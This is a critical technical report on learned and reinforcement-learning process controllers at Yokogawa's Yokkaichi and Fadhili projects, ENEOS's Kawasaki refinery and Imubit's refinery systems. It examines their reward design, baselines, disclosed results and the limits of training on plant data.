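Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used a training rig that Yokogawa says it tested in 2019. Water enters the highest of three tanks and runs down through the other two, and the controller adjusts the inflow valve to try to hold the bottom tank's level at 30%. This is difficult because a change at the valve takes time to reach the bottom tank. Because the rig had only one valve to control, the team used plain KDPP and did not test the factorial step.

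Every two seconds the program changed the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. It received three tank levels, two flow rates and the valve position, and earned

reward = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

so a perfect level earned 3 points and an empty tank earned 0. Each trial started with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 steps. Training took 30 trials, or about four hours, and the team repeated the whole exercise ten times.

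The first version read the instruments once per step and failed to hold the water level steady. The second read them four times per step, which let it detect how the water was moving. It settled within 5% of the target in 82 seconds, while a PID controller took 208 seconds because it overshot. The learned controller opened the valve fully at the start and began closing it before the water reached 30%.

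After settling, though, PID was more accurate, averaging 29.96% compared with 31.36% for the learned controller. The reward helps explain the difference, because a level of 31.36% still earns 95% of the maximum, whereas PID keeps correcting as long as any error accumulates. The speed comparison overstates the learned controller's advantage, because Takami and colleagues tuned the PID loop with a 1942 method known for producing overshoot. A gentler tuning might have closed much of the gap. The published results cover only filling the tank from empty, not recovery from a disturbance.

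Yokogawa's marketing emphasizes that FKDPP needs fewer trials than general reinforcement learning, and Chemical Processing repeats a figure of 30. That is also the number of trials on the water rig, which had one valve and responded within minutes. Thirty trials of 200 moves come to 6,000 moves. At one move every 15 minutes, the operators' pace at Yokkaichi, those moves would take about two months on the real column, and a half-trained policy would make many of them. The same moves would take about two days on JSR's simulator.

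The number of trials in the final training run also leaves out the earlier runs engineers need to find settings that work. In *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (2022), Zhu, Takami and colleagues acknowledge that this trial and error takes up much of the time needed to set up a reinforcement-learning controller. They proposed a more cautious method and compared it with another on the vinyl acetate simulator. The other method performed well only within a narrow range of settings.

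### What the Yokkaichi reward might look like

The water rig had one goal, but the Yokkaichi controller had to balance level, quality and waste heat. Neither company has published the reward that combined these three goals. Gopalakrishnan describes it only in general terms, as points for moving towards the desired result and a programmed penalty for moving away from it or towards set boundaries.

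A simple reward of this kind, invented here for illustration, could be

reward = −(level error) − w × (steam use) − 50 if the product is off-spec

with the level error in percentage points, steam in tonnes an hour, and w as the weight on steam. Compare a cautious policy, with a typical level error of 1 point and 8 tonnes of steam, with a thrifty one that accepts an error of 4 points to get by on 5 tonnes. If w is 0.5, the cautious policy scores −5 and the thrifty one −6.5. If w is 2, the scores are −17 and −14, and the thrifty policy wins. The policies change places at w = 1, where a tonne of steam costs as much as a point of level error.

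The penalty for off-spec product does not rule it out either. Suppose w is 2 and the thrifty policy makes off-spec product 5% of the time. The penalty lowers its average total by 2.5 points to −16.5, which still beats the cautious policy. At 10%, the thrifty policy would lose. Training would therefore favour a policy that spoils one hour's product in twenty, unless engineers noticed and raised the penalty.

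That makes the reward one of the most informative things the companies could release. It would show how much unsteadiness they were willing to accept for the 40% cut in steam, and whether the high readings during the trials came from a flaw in the controller or from a trade-off that the reward encouraged.

### Explainable and robust?

Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among FKDPP's benefits. This has some basis, because the kernel lets an engineer trace a valve move to the stored samples that contributed most to it. But a preference may combine hundreds of samples with positive and negative weights, and a list of them does not give an operator a usable reason for the move. Neither the thesis nor the water-rig paper reports a test of whether people could understand or predict the controller's moves.

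The researchers worked out why the rig's early valve closing made sense by looking at a graph of the valve. Engineers can do the same with any controller, including a neural network. At Yokkaichi, the team's screening of models contributed at least as much to explainability as the algorithm did.

Yokogawa also claims that the controller can handle situations it has not met before, "to a certain extent". That qualification matters because the kernel helps little far from the training data. With the similarity function in Cui's tests, a situation at distance ρ from a stored sample has a similarity of 0.37, and one at three times that distance has a similarity of 0.0001. If a new situation is that far from every stored sample, the preferences for all moves are close to zero and the controller has almost no basis for choosing among them. Robustness therefore depends on how varied the simulated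 conditions were. The year of operation at Yokkaichi is better evidence about robustness than the published experiments, although the training data may have covered much of that year's weather.

The kernel-based test that decides whether a sample is new enough to store could also run in the plant, to warn operators when the column enters conditions unlike any in the controller's training. Yokogawa's announcements do not mention such an alarm.

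## What happened when the same method went to a Saudi gas plant?

On 29 October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several controllers trained with FKDPP were running acid gas removal at Fadhili, a gas plant owned by Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company. Fadhili is a harder test of the method than Yokkaichi, where the controller sets two valves on one column. Acid gas removal has more interacting parts and handles a poisonous gas.

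### Washing acid out of natural gas

Raw natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrosive, and carbon dioxide, which has no value as fuel and forms an acid in wet pipes. Gas plants remove both with alkanolamine solutions that circulate in a closed loop, as the Aramco engineers Alshafei and Alharbi (2025) explain in *Soft Sensing Alkanolamine Concentration for Intelligent Circulation Optimization*. Alkanolamines, or amines, bind acid gases when cool and release them when hot.

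The gas enters the bottom of a tall vessel called the absorber and rises through a downward flow of cool amine solution. Treated gas leaves at the top. The amine, which has absorbed the acid gas, flows to a second column, the regenerator, where steam heats it until it releases that gas. Pumps then send the amine through coolers and back to the absorber.

Operators mainly have to decide how much amine to circulate and how much steam to use to regenerate it. Too little amine leaves more hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas than the specification allows, while too much wastes energy because every extra cubic metre has to be pumped, heated and cooled. Excess steam also wastes energy, but if the regenerator gets too little, the amine returns to the absorber still carrying acid gas and picks up less on its next pass.

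A hypothetical plant needs 100 cubic metres of amine an hour on a mild day and more on a hot one. To be safe, its operators might circulate 120 all the time. A controller that adjusted the flow as conditions changed might average 105, a cut of 12.5%. If each cubic metre takes 120 kg of steam to regenerate, steam use also falls by 12.5%, from 14.4 to 12.6 tonnes an hour.

### Why this is harder than one column's level

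The absorber and the regenerator share the same liquid, so a change in one affects the other, which in turn affects the first. If a controller reduces steam at the regenerator, the amine returns less clean, and some minutes later the hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas starts to rise. The absorber then needs more amine, and the larger flow needs more steam. A controller that took only the regenerator into account would register the initial steam saving but not the later increase.

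Amine also absorbs less gas on hot afternoons, because the coolers work less well and leave it warmer. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* names thermal effects and changes in the feed gas as the two things that often cause problems for conventional control of these units.

Mistakes can also do more harm than at Yokkaichi, where butadiene is dangerous too but the level swings Yokogawa described mainly threatened product quality. A few hundred parts per million of hydrogen sulphide in air can kill a person. The absorber usually runs at high pressure and the regenerator at low pressure, and a pool of liquid at the bottom of the absorber keeps gas from flowing into the regenerator. If the outlet valve opens too far and the pool drains, high-pressure gas can rush into equipment built for much lower pressure. Plants install interlocks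 to guard against this.

### What Yokogawa installed

Yokogawa calls each of the Fadhili controllers an "agent". It built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it and evaluated their "reliability and validity". It then connected them to the plant's DCS, Yokogawa's own CENTUM VP, so that the plant's existing safety functions would still apply. Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases, each optimising more sections of the unit, until they controlled what the company calls the core process.

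The announcement does not state the number of agents, the equipment each one controls, the sections covered in each phase or what the reliability check involved. It also does not make clear whether the agents set the valves themselves or write setpoints for ordinary PID loops, which then adjust the valves. Yokogawa writes that the agents "directly and autonomously control" the operation, and in 2022 it had reserved the term "autonomous control" for controllers that set valves. But a footnote to the Fadhili announcement defines autonomous control AI as AI that can work out the best method of control and cope, to a certain extent, with unfamiliar situations. A controller that only wrote setpoints could meet that definition.

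It is also unclear how the agents coordinate. Yokogawa's announcement describes them as coordinated, while Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan told Chemical Processing that they work "independently" and complement each other. Both descriptions could be true. Engineers might have trained the agents together in one simulator, so that each learned how the others tend to act, and then let each run its own policy. Or the agents might exchange messages in the plant, like the local policies in *Local Control Is All You Need*. The difference would matter most when an operator switches one agent off, because the process would no longer respond to the remaining agents as it did in training.

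Engineer Live's article describes a high-fidelity simulator, tests against a wide range of disturbances, checks on how the agents behaved near their limits, and interlocks that stayed intact. All of this would be normal practice. But these details add little, because the article gives no source for them and Yokogawa's announcement doesn't mention them.

*Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by Yokogawa staff, is a better guide to how the company usually works. It describes a process that starts with two years of the customer's operating records. Yokogawa uses deep learning to fit a simulator to those records, trains the FKDPP controller on the simulator, and installs the trained controller on an on-site computer called a Control AI Station. The station exchanges values with the DCS through OPC, a common standard for industrial data.

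If Fadhili followed this pattern, its simulator would be weak on upsets that did not occur in those two years. The Yokkaichi team, by contrast, started from design data. Yokogawa has not disclosed which kind of simulator it built for Aramco, which would be especially useful to know for a unit that handles hydrogen sulphide.

### A 10 to 15% cut, compared with what?

According to Yokogawa, initial results showed amine and steam use down 10% to 15%, power use down around 5%, a steadier process and much less manual intervention, "despite ambient condition changes". The announcement gives no baseline or dates.

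"Amine usage" could mean the amount in circulation or the fresh amine the plant buys to replace losses. Circulation seems more likely, because it would explain why amine and steam fell by the same percentage. As in the hypothetical plant above, circulating less amine cuts steam use almost automatically, so the two figures may describe a single improvement.

The power figure also fits, because a 12.5% cut in pumping would reduce the total by 5% if amine pumps used 40% of the electricity that Yokogawa counted. The three numbers are believable together, but they are weaker evidence than three separate savings.

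Yokogawa also did not report how much hydrogen sulphide remained in the treated gas, before or after. Without that figure, readers can't judge whether the saving was a good one, because any operator can save amine and steam by accepting a smaller safety margin. "Improved process stability" suggests that the gas stayed within specification, but Yokogawa did not report how many hours the gas was off-spec, before or after.

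Another possibility is that conditions changed. If the plant received 12.5% less acid gas during the test than in the comparison period, it would have needed roughly 12.5% less amine under any controller. Cooler weather would also have reduced the amine needed, but by less.

Correcting for operating conditions and air temperature reversed the verdict on an energy-saving drive at Yokogawa's Komagane factory, according to *YOKOGAWAのAI技術と省エネルギー* (Kobuchi 小渕, 2025), slides for a METI committee by the manager who first approached JSR. The factory first judged the drive by how much liquefied petroleum gas it burned. Its engineers then built a model that predicted gas use from operating conditions and air temperature, and judged the results again with those effects removed. Yokogawa and Aramco have not said whether they made a similar correction at Fadhili.

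Aramco has endorsed the project but has not endorsed the reported savings. Khalid Y. Al Qahtani, its senior vice president for engineering services, calls the collaboration one of many AI initiatives and an important milestone in the announcement, but cites no savings. Yokogawa's chief executive, Kunimasa Shigeno, says that the results "have already exceeded expectations", but doesn't say what the expectations were. Aramco's engineers were also looking at other ways to save amine. Alshafei and Alharbi's paper describes an inferential model that estimates the amine's strength to help decide how much to circulate. If Fadhili had adopted a similar tool at about the same time, it would be hard to tell whether that tool or Yokogawa's controller produced the saving.

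### Trial or standing authority?

In October 2025, Yokogawa wrote that the implementation was "undergoing a detailed evaluation", though it also described the agents as successfully implemented and commissioned, words that engineers normally use for equipment entering regular service. In an interview that Chemical Processing published that December, Gopalakrishnan called the Aramco job a proof of concept. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* repeats the initial results and describes the evaluation as unfinished.

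Yokogawa's public statements during 2026 reveal little about how the evaluation went. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), a set of Yokogawa conference slides from July, gives Yokkaichi as its only example of FKDPP in a plant and does not mention Fadhili. In November, Yokogawa exhibited at ADIPEC, a large energy trade show in Abu Dhabi, where it would have had an obvious reason to advertise a success at an Aramco plant. Waters's account of the exhibit, *Yokogawa showcases AI-enabled autonomous technologies at ADIPEC*, covers alarm management, smart sensors and robots, but not FKDPP. At the same show, Norinao Sato, who heads Yokogawa's Middle East and Africa business, mentioned projects that apply AI to "selected assets and control loops", according to Oil Review Middle East's *Exclusive interview with Norinao Sato*. The summary of that interview names no plants.

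These omissions are only weak evidence of trouble, since Aramco may restrict what its suppliers can publish and a slow evaluation would be reasonable for a unit like this. But the omissions are a little surprising for a project that Yokogawa had called a historic milestone a year earlier.

Aramco's general policy also leaves unclear whether the Fadhili agents run in closed loop. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026) reports that Aramco lets AI agents act autonomously within guardrails, one of which is that a human remains in the loop. If that meant a human had to approve each move, the Fadhili agents would be advisory. It more likely means that operators watch and can step in, which is compatible with closed-loop control.

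According to Yokogawa, the agents were running in closed loop by October 2025. These statements do not show whether the agents have standing authority or were still on trial a year later.

### Beer, a furnace and other uses

Yokogawa also promotes FKDPP with a brewing project. Craft Bank, a small brewer in Kyoto Prefecture, used to ferment its beer at a constant temperature. Yokogawa built a simulation of the process, and FKDPP produced a temperature schedule for the tank. According to Control Global, the schedule cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240, and the beer met all its quality criteria.

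The brewmaster reviewed the algorithm's schedule and set the tank temperatures by hand. The schedule was also worked out in advance and did not react to what the yeast was doing, so the algorithm was a planning tool, not a closed-loop controller.

Yokogawa launched a service in February 2023 that does allow closed-loop control (Yokogawa, 2023). Customers use Yokogawa's software to train an FKDPP model and install it on an edge controller, a small industrial computer mounted close to the equipment it runs. Yokogawa designed the software for people who are not AI experts and released it worldwide, but offered consulting and training first in Japan. The controller can act as often as every 0.01 seconds, whereas the operators at Yokkaichi moved their valves about every 15 minutes. This speed makes it better suited to single machines than to whole process units.

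Yokogawa tested the service on an experimental furnace. An automatically tuned PID controller took about 30 minutes to settle at the target temperature, while the learned controller took about 10 and overshot less. Automatic tuning is a fairer baseline than the 1942 method used in the water-tank experiment, though careful manual tuning might have narrowed the gap. The packaged product controlled real equipment in this test, but Yokogawa's launch announcement did not mention any factory or plant that had bought it.

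Donepudi and colleagues write that Yokogawa is exploring the use of FKDPP on separators and other oil and gas equipment, and Gopalakrishnan said that the Yokkaichi plant had begun to look at using it elsewhere on its site. In Yokogawa's own accounts, Yokkaichi and Fadhili appear to be the only named process plants where the algorithm has directly controlled equipment.

The time each project takes may be part of the reason. Gopalakrishnan estimated that a typical deployment takes one to two years, including testing and validation. Donepudi and colleagues, also writing for Yokogawa, criticise conventional APC for taking seven or eight months to install. The two estimates may not cover the same stages, but they don't support the idea that FKDPP's quick learning makes projects quick.

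### How the disclosure compares with Yokkaichi

| | Yokkaichi | Fadhili |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment under control | Two reboiler valves | "Core process" of acid gas removal |
| Earlier method | Manual, after PID and APC failed | Some manual intervention, otherwise undisclosed |
| Hand-entry stage | Three or six months | Undisclosed |
| Closed-loop trial | 35 days, with dates | Undisclosed |
| Baseline for steam saving | Steam previously used to hold the level | Undisclosed |
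| Faults found in testing | Swings in level and quality | Undisclosed |
| Outcome | Formal adoption in March 2023 | Evaluation under way in October 2025 |

Yokogawa's first announcement about Yokkaichi gave the length of the trial but no energy figure, while its Fadhili announcement gave a percentage for energy but not the length of the trial. Without the length, it is harder to judge how many hot days, feed changes and equipment faults the controller might have met.

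Much of what is known about Yokkaichi, including the faults during hand entry, comes from the plant owners' reports to METI's safety council, not from Yokogawa. The council's minutes also help readers check later claims. Chai's slides report that the Yokkaichi controller had zero "model change and tuning" after a plant modification in its second year. That may refer to a later event than the replacement of the model in 2022, but the minutes show that zero does not describe the controller's whole history. For Fadhili, the savings, the safety checks and the account of the rollout all come from the announcement by the company that sold the system, which the trade press has mostly repeated.

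## What controls the crude unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery?

ENEOS uses the system it developed with Preferred Networks to run the butadiene extraction unit and the crude distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery. The crude distillation unit does the first step in refining, separating crude oil into products such as naphtha, kerosene and diesel.

The Yokogawa controller at Yokkaichi belongs to a different project. ENEOS Materials, a separate company in the ENEOS group, runs it. The projects are easy to confuse because both began with butadiene, received the same METI subsidy and reported to the same safety council. But they have different developers and, according to the published descriptions, use different methods. ENEOS is a co-developer at Kawasaki, whereas ENEOS Materials is Yokogawa's customer at Yokkaichi.

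### From a two-day trial to continuous operation

ENEOS and Preferred Networks began working on plant control in 2018 and formed a strategic partnership a year later. ENEOS expected many of its experienced operators to retire. According to METI's casebook, the company knew of no plant that AI had already run automatically, so it looked for a developer with very strong AI skills and tested the idea on a limited problem before committing to full development.

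In slides shown to the safety council that March, ENEOS (2021) describes two models, built one after the other. A stabilising model keeps the unit within its limits when something disturbs it. An optimising model also steers the unit towards the most profitable point inside those limits. Each had to pass through simulation, then advisory operation on the real unit, then automatic control. After work in fiscal 2019, ENEOS had concluded that the stabilising model could run the real butadiene unit. The subsidised project was to add an optimising model there and develop a stabilising model for the crude unit. According to the slides, ENEOS still had to correct for differences between the simulator and the real equipment and make sure the AI was reliable.

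The companies announced their first public result, a two-day closed-loop run on the butadiene unit, in Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant Using AI* (2021). ENEOS's Japanese version adds that the system monitored 25 temperatures, pressures, flows and product properties, operated 12 valves at once, and kept the unit steady through disturbances such as changes in feed rate. According to METI's minutes, ENEOS told the council in March 2022 that nobody moved a valve by hand and no alarm sounded. It also said the system was meant for steady running and did not cover start-up or shutdown.

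That was a good result, but few equipment faults and little variety in weather are likely to occur in two days. The companies then ran repeated tests before starting continuous operation in January 2023. They have not published the number or length of those tests.

EnkiAI's *ENEOS AI Strategy 2025*, a market analysis, credits the partners with a "world-first 40-day continuous autonomous operation" of a large plant unit. The companies' announcements and ENEOS's reports to METI don't mention such a run. The figure could come from one of the undated tests, but it should not count as a result without a primary source.

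The crude unit followed a year later. In March 2023, ENEOS told the council that the system could almost keep the unit stable in steady operation, and that trials of switching between crude oils would start in April, according to METI's minutes. The system began running the unit continuously in January 2024, and ENEOS (2024) announced this in May.

ENEOS's undated web page, *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes both units as in regular operation under the system, which amounts to standing permission to control them. ENEOS has not published its criteria for granting that permission or the share of time the system is in control. ENEOS Materials did report that share for Yokkaichi.

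### Forecast, then search

ENEOS gave its fullest public account of the method to the council in March 2022. The system uses current operating data to quickly forecast how the important readings will change. It then searches for the best valve moves that keep those readings within their upper and lower limits, and sends them to the plant's control system. It repeats this process every few minutes.

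Suppose, as an invented example, that an impurity in the butadiene is at 80 parts per million and must stay below 100. The model predicts that it will reach 108 in 40 minutes if nobody adjusts the valves. The program tests possible adjustments on the model, finds a set that would keep the peak to 95, and makes them. If new readings a few minutes later showed the impurity rising more slowly than expected, the program would choose a smaller correction in its next search.

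Speed matters because 12 valves with three possible moves each give 531,441 combinations at every step. ENEOS has not explained how its search narrows them down.

The forecasting model learned from past plant data, a large amount of simulator data and a little of the operators' know-how. ENEOS did not say why it needed the simulator, but it is well known that plant records alone can mislead a model about cause and effect. Operators add cooling when a temperature is rising, so in the records more cooling often goes with higher temperatures. A model trained only on those records could wrongly predict that cooling heats the column. In a simulator, engineers can move each valve independently, so the model can learn what each move does.

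The Kawasaki system appears to use supervised regression, not reinforcement learning. The best evidence is the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), which lists the Kawasaki method as supervised regression and the Yokkaichi method as reinforcement learning. In supervised regression, a program receives past readings together with what happened next, and adjusts its model until the forecasts fit. The Kawasaki model learned how the process behaves rather than which move to make, as the Yokkaichi controller did.

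On this description, the Kawasaki system closely resembles MPC with a learned model, so it is only partly a learned controller. This design helps operators because the system can show them forecasts of what will happen with and without its action. In 2021 ENEOS said it wanted an AI that could explain its recommendations, and these forecasts provide a partial explanation.

But the ministries' summary dates from March 2021, nearly three years before the crude unit entered continuous operation, and the design may have changed. The algorithm that runs the unit today is undisclosed. The published descriptions do not identify the type of model, the search algorithm or how the system incorporates the operators' know-how. *Petrochemical Plant Operation with Autonomous AI Control*, a conference talk by the ENEOS engineer Ito, covered the crude unit, but its abstract contains no technical details.

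It is also unclear whether the system sets the valves directly. The companies say that it "adjusts" them, and according to the ministries' summary, its output goes straight into plant operation. *On Best Practice of Quality Management for ML-Based Systems* (Maruyama, 2024) describes an unnamed refinery system that closely matches this one. In that system, fixed rules check that valve openings stay within a permitted range, which suggests direct control. However, engineers also speak loosely of "moving a valve" when they change the setpoint of the PID loop that controls it, and ENEOS has not said whether its system acts through such loops.

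### Fewer valves than planned

The system that entered regular service on each unit was smaller than the one ENEOS had first described.

| | Sensors | Factors monitored | Valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene unit, March 2021 plan | Undisclosed | 20–30 | 10–20 |
| Butadiene unit, two-day trial | Undisclosed | 25 | 12 |
| Butadiene unit, from January 2023 | 363 | 13 | 9 |
| Crude unit, March 2021 plan | Undisclosed | 70–80 | 30–40 |
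| Crude unit, from January 2024 | 930 | 24 | 13 |

The sensors supply data for the forecasts. The factors are the readings that the system is meant to control. On both units, the factors outnumber the valves. No controller can use 13 valves to hold 24 readings at 24 separately chosen values, so the system has to let most of the readings vary within a range.

On the butadiene unit, the number of factors fell by almost half between the trial and continuous operation, and the number of valves fell by three. On the crude unit, the system operates somewhere between a third and just over 40% of the valves that ENEOS had expected. The companies have not explained either change. They may have found that the other valves hardly mattered, left them to conventional loops that already worked well, or counted differently. A smaller system is also easier to test.

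The reduction does affect what "autonomous operation" means, though, because the thirteen valves are only part of the crude unit, and conventional control or an operator has to handle the rest. The companies have not described how that work is divided. Even so, the crude unit is a much larger job than the two valves at Yokkaichi.

### Switching crude oils

A crude unit heats crude oil in a furnace and feeds it to a tall column. The lightest products leave at the top, kerosene and diesel leave through outlets along the side, and the heaviest material leaves at the bottom. The amount of each product available depends on the crude, and a refinery changes crudes as new cargoes arrive.

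If a unit processing 1,000 cubic metres an hour switches from a crude containing 20% naphtha to one containing 30%, the available naphtha rises from 200 to 300 cubic metres an hour. If the outlet flows stayed the same, the extra 100 would have to leave with the heavier products. Naphtha in the kerosene lowers its flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can catch fire, so the kerosene could fail its specification. The column's temperatures, its reflux and the furnace's heat supply have to change too, and they affect one another.

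The change also takes time, during which the column receives a shifting mixture of the two crudes, so the mixture has changed by the time a laboratory result arrives. A learned model's training data may include many records of each crude in steady running but few of that particular switch, or none if the crude is new to the refinery. Switching is therefore a much better test than steady running, and ENEOS was right to treat it as a separate stage.

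ENEOS's evidence that the system passed is a chart with a caption saying that the system kept the unit stable during a switch between crudes. The only other trend chart in the May 2024 announcement had already appeared in the previous year's butadiene announcement. A chart of one switch can show that the system coped on that occasion, but not how many switches it has handled, how different the crudes were, how often operators took over, or whether a good operator would have done better.

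An earlier chart, from the two-day trial, shows the system's forecast that a product property would exceed its upper limit without any action, alongside its forecast of a lower path with its recommended moves. ENEOS told the council that the real reading rose as forecast and that the system then held it down. This is useful evidence that the system forecast the rise correctly. But the chart compares the system's moves with leaving the valves alone, and an operator watching the same reading would also have acted.

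A fair comparison would cover a few dozen switches handled by operators and a similar number handled by the system, and report how far the products strayed from specification and how long the unit took to settle after each one. The crude unit has run under the system since January 2024, so it should have gone through enough switches for this.

### Better than manual operation, by how much?

Preferred Networks announced in 2023 that the butadiene system achieved "higher economy and efficiency than manual operations". The 2024 announcement claims higher stability and efficiency for the crude unit. Neither announcement gives figures for energy, yield, off-spec product or money saved. The only quantified results are that there were no manual valve moves or alarms during the two-day trial.

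ENEOS probably has better data than this. The ministries' summary said the project would measure success partly by the number of DCS alarms, which the system should bring as close to zero as possible. Another measure converted production and energy efficiency into a single sum of money, which the system should keep above a certain level. Publishing either measure from before and after the system was introduced would be more informative than the general claims.

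The source of the savings is unclear as well. In December 2021, the companies said they still hoped to introduce a model for efficient, energy-saving operation. They may have added it by 2023, or the stabilising model may have saved money by itself, since a steadier unit can run closer to its limits. The difference matters for the crude unit because the subsidised project there covered only a stabilising model.

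The casebook also lists some expected benefits, such as freeing operators to inspect equipment and keeping the plant running with few staff during an epidemic. ENEOS has not reported any change in staffing or inspections.

### Plans for other refineries

In March 2022, ENEOS hoped to have the system on several of Kawasaki's main units by about fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025, and then extend it to all its sites. After the crude unit, it planned to move on to the catalytic cracker and the catalytic reformer, where chemical reactions change the oil itself. The companies said in 2023 and 2024 they would later sell the system to others.

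ENEOS told the council in March 2022 that development was extremely difficult and expensive, and it raised the same problems a year later. In its February 2024 slides, ENEOS (2024) reported that the system was in constant use on the butadiene unit and asked METI to consider long-term subsidies, because such projects were likely to take years. The slides do not mention the crude unit, although the companies later said continuous operation there had begun in January 2024.

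Two years later, Kawasaki was still the only example in ENEOS Holdings' *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group* (2026), an interview with the company's head of IT planning. The interview also mentions a target of AI maintenance systems at nine refineries by fiscal 2026, but that target does not cover this controller. ENEOS's web page on automatic operation names only the two Kawasaki units. Neither source mentions an outside customer.

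According to the casebook, the aim is a general-purpose AI for ordinary refining and petrochemical units. The crude unit took almost three years to go from the March 2021 plan to continuous operation, even though the partners had already built a system for the butadiene unit. Money may partly explain the slow spread, since the IT head said ENEOS could not afford every technology it wanted. But the pace also suggests that much of the work has to be redone for each new unit.

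## How do Imubit's refinery controllers work, and what do refiners report?

Imubit, a Houston company founded in 2016, first trains a neural network to forecast how a unit will behave, much as ENEOS and Preferred Networks did at Kawasaki. The Kawasaki system then searches for good moves every few minutes while the plant runs. Imubit instead uses the forecasting network as a simulator to train a second network that chooses the moves. The finished controller usually writes setpoints.

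Many of the reported results come from fluid catalytic crackers (FCCs) and the columns around them. An FCC turns heavy oil into gasoline and lighter products by mixing it with hot powdered catalyst in a vertical pipe called the riser. A hotter riser converts more of the oil, but it also makes more gas and coke, which other equipment has to handle.

### Two networks, one trained inside the other

The work has three steps, according to *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond* (2025), by Travis Legrande of the refiner Big West Oil and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit. An Imubit patent, *Controller training based on historical data* (Cohen and Cohen, 2021), gives more detail, but it covers many variants, and Imubit's products may use only some of them.

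Imubit first builds inferentials by fitting laboratory results to sensor readings taken around the same time. If a laboratory tests a product four times a day and sensors record every 15 seconds, five years of records give about 7,300 laboratory results to learn from, but more than 10 million sets of sensor readings.

Next comes the simulator, which the patent calls the predictor. It is a neural network of the form

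next readings = f(recent readings, recent control moves, recent disturbances)

Tan (2026), an Imubit consultant, writes in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* that the recent period is normally one to two hours.

To forecast hours ahead, the predictor must use its own earlier forecasts as inputs, so small errors can build up. If each one-minute forecast added 0.05 degrees of error, the predicted temperature would be off by 3 degrees after an hour. The patent therefore describes a version of training that scores whole sequences of forecasts. It also describes testing the predictor on records not used in training, and starting work on the controller only once the predictor is accurate enough.

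The controller then trains in that simulator. For each training episode, the program sets a starting state, the disturbances to come, and the limits and prices that apply. The controller chooses a move, the predictor forecasts the effect, and the two alternate for anything from ten steps to more than a thousand. The program scores the episode and adjusts the controller to raise the score. One scoring formula in the patent is

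reward = sum over all steps of [ −β₁ × (pressure above its limit) − β₂ × |quality − goal| + β₃ × product flow × price ]

where engineers choose the weights β₁, β₂ and β₃. With all three at 1, a step that is 0.5 bar over the pressure limit, misses the quality goal by 1 point and makes product worth 10 scores 8.5.

Limits, goals and prices are also inputs to the controller. Hwang and Mukund (2022) write in *FCC unit yield improvement with artificial intelligence* that Imubit sets limits and either prices or targets at random across millions of simulated situations. One trained controller can therefore follow changing prices, which a policy trained on one fixed reward could not do. If gasoline becomes less valuable, staff enter the new price and the controller shifts towards other products without retraining.

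Limits in the reward are only penalties, but engineers can separately cap the setpoints that the controller writes. They cannot cap product quality directly because it results from the setpoints, so keeping it within limits depends on how accurate the predictor is.

The patent lists several ways to adjust the controller's weights, including trying small random changes and keeping those that raise the score, and using policy-gradient methods, a standard family in reinforcement learning. Imubit says it trains its current controllers with reinforcement learning, but it does not name the specific method in its public descriptions.

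Imubit installs one copy of the controller at the refinery and keeps another in the cloud, where engineers can test scenarios. Tan writes that the system "continuously learns", but also that Imubit retrains its models periodically. The on-site copy is also isolated from the training software. It therefore probably stays fixed between updates, as at Yokkaichi.

### What plant records hide

Legrande and McCloud acknowledge that a model cannot fully learn the effects of setpoints that never moved, and recommend using many years of data covering different feeds and market conditions.

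Engineers who build conventional models often run a step test, in which they deliberately move an input and watch the response. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) points out that these tests disturb production and take up operators' time. Without them, though, engineers can have few changes to learn from, because on some continuous processes a target may change only once in several months.

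A model can also learn cause and effect backwards, as in the Kawasaki cooling example. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) warns engineers about the same problem with reflux, which operators and controllers add when a column's top product is not pure enough.

According to Imubit's patent, the network can be trained without information about the old controller's rules. That works if the records contain everything the old controller or the operators reacted to, because the network can then separate the reason for a move from its effect. It may fail if an operator added reflux after a phone call about the next batch of feed, since the call is not in the data.

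The way plants store data can also obscure cause and effect. The storage software, called a historian, often saves space by keeping only some readings and drawing straight lines between them. Suppose a temperature is steady at 150 degrees when an operator opens a valve at minute five. It starts to climb at minute six and reaches 150.8 by minute ten. A historian set to allow an error of half a degree may keep only the readings from minutes zero and ten, so the stored temperature starts rising five minutes before the valve moves.

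Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, tested a common version of this method on three flow signals from BP. Compression changed the signals' averages and reduced their apparent variation. Two signals that had tested as linear tested as nonlinear once the data were compressed by a factor of more than three. This matters for a product whose main attraction is capturing nonlinear behaviour, because some of the nonlinearity it learns could come from the historian's compression. In another plant's archive, the same researchers found signals compressed by a factor of more than 90. The method is still in use, and the industrial software company AVEVA describes it in its historian's documentation.

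A controller trained on recorded data can exploit gaps in the records, even if they contain no errors. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on such controllers, calls this problem distributional shift, the difficulty of valuing actions that the records do not contain. Researchers at Imperial College London still rated it a central difficulty in November 2026. Their paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026), notes that picking the action with the highest estimated value can favour actions that are poorly represented in the data.

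Those papers concern methods that use no process model, but a controller trained in a learned simulator has a similar weakness. Suppose operators always kept a riser between 520°C and 530°C, and the predictor wrongly forecasts 2% more gasoline at 540°C with no extra coke. Training would push the controller towards 540°C because the simulator contains nothing to correct the forecast. Testing the predictor on records not used in training would not expose the mistake, since those records also stop at 530°C.

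Engineers can reduce the risk by restricting the controller to familiar settings, though this also rules out some real improvements. Hwang and Mukund describe another check, in which Imubit plots how strongly each variable responds to each setting across the plant's history, and the refinery's experts judge whether the direction and size of each response make sense. This should catch a reversed effect like the one in the reflux example, but it is less useful for conditions the experts have never seen.

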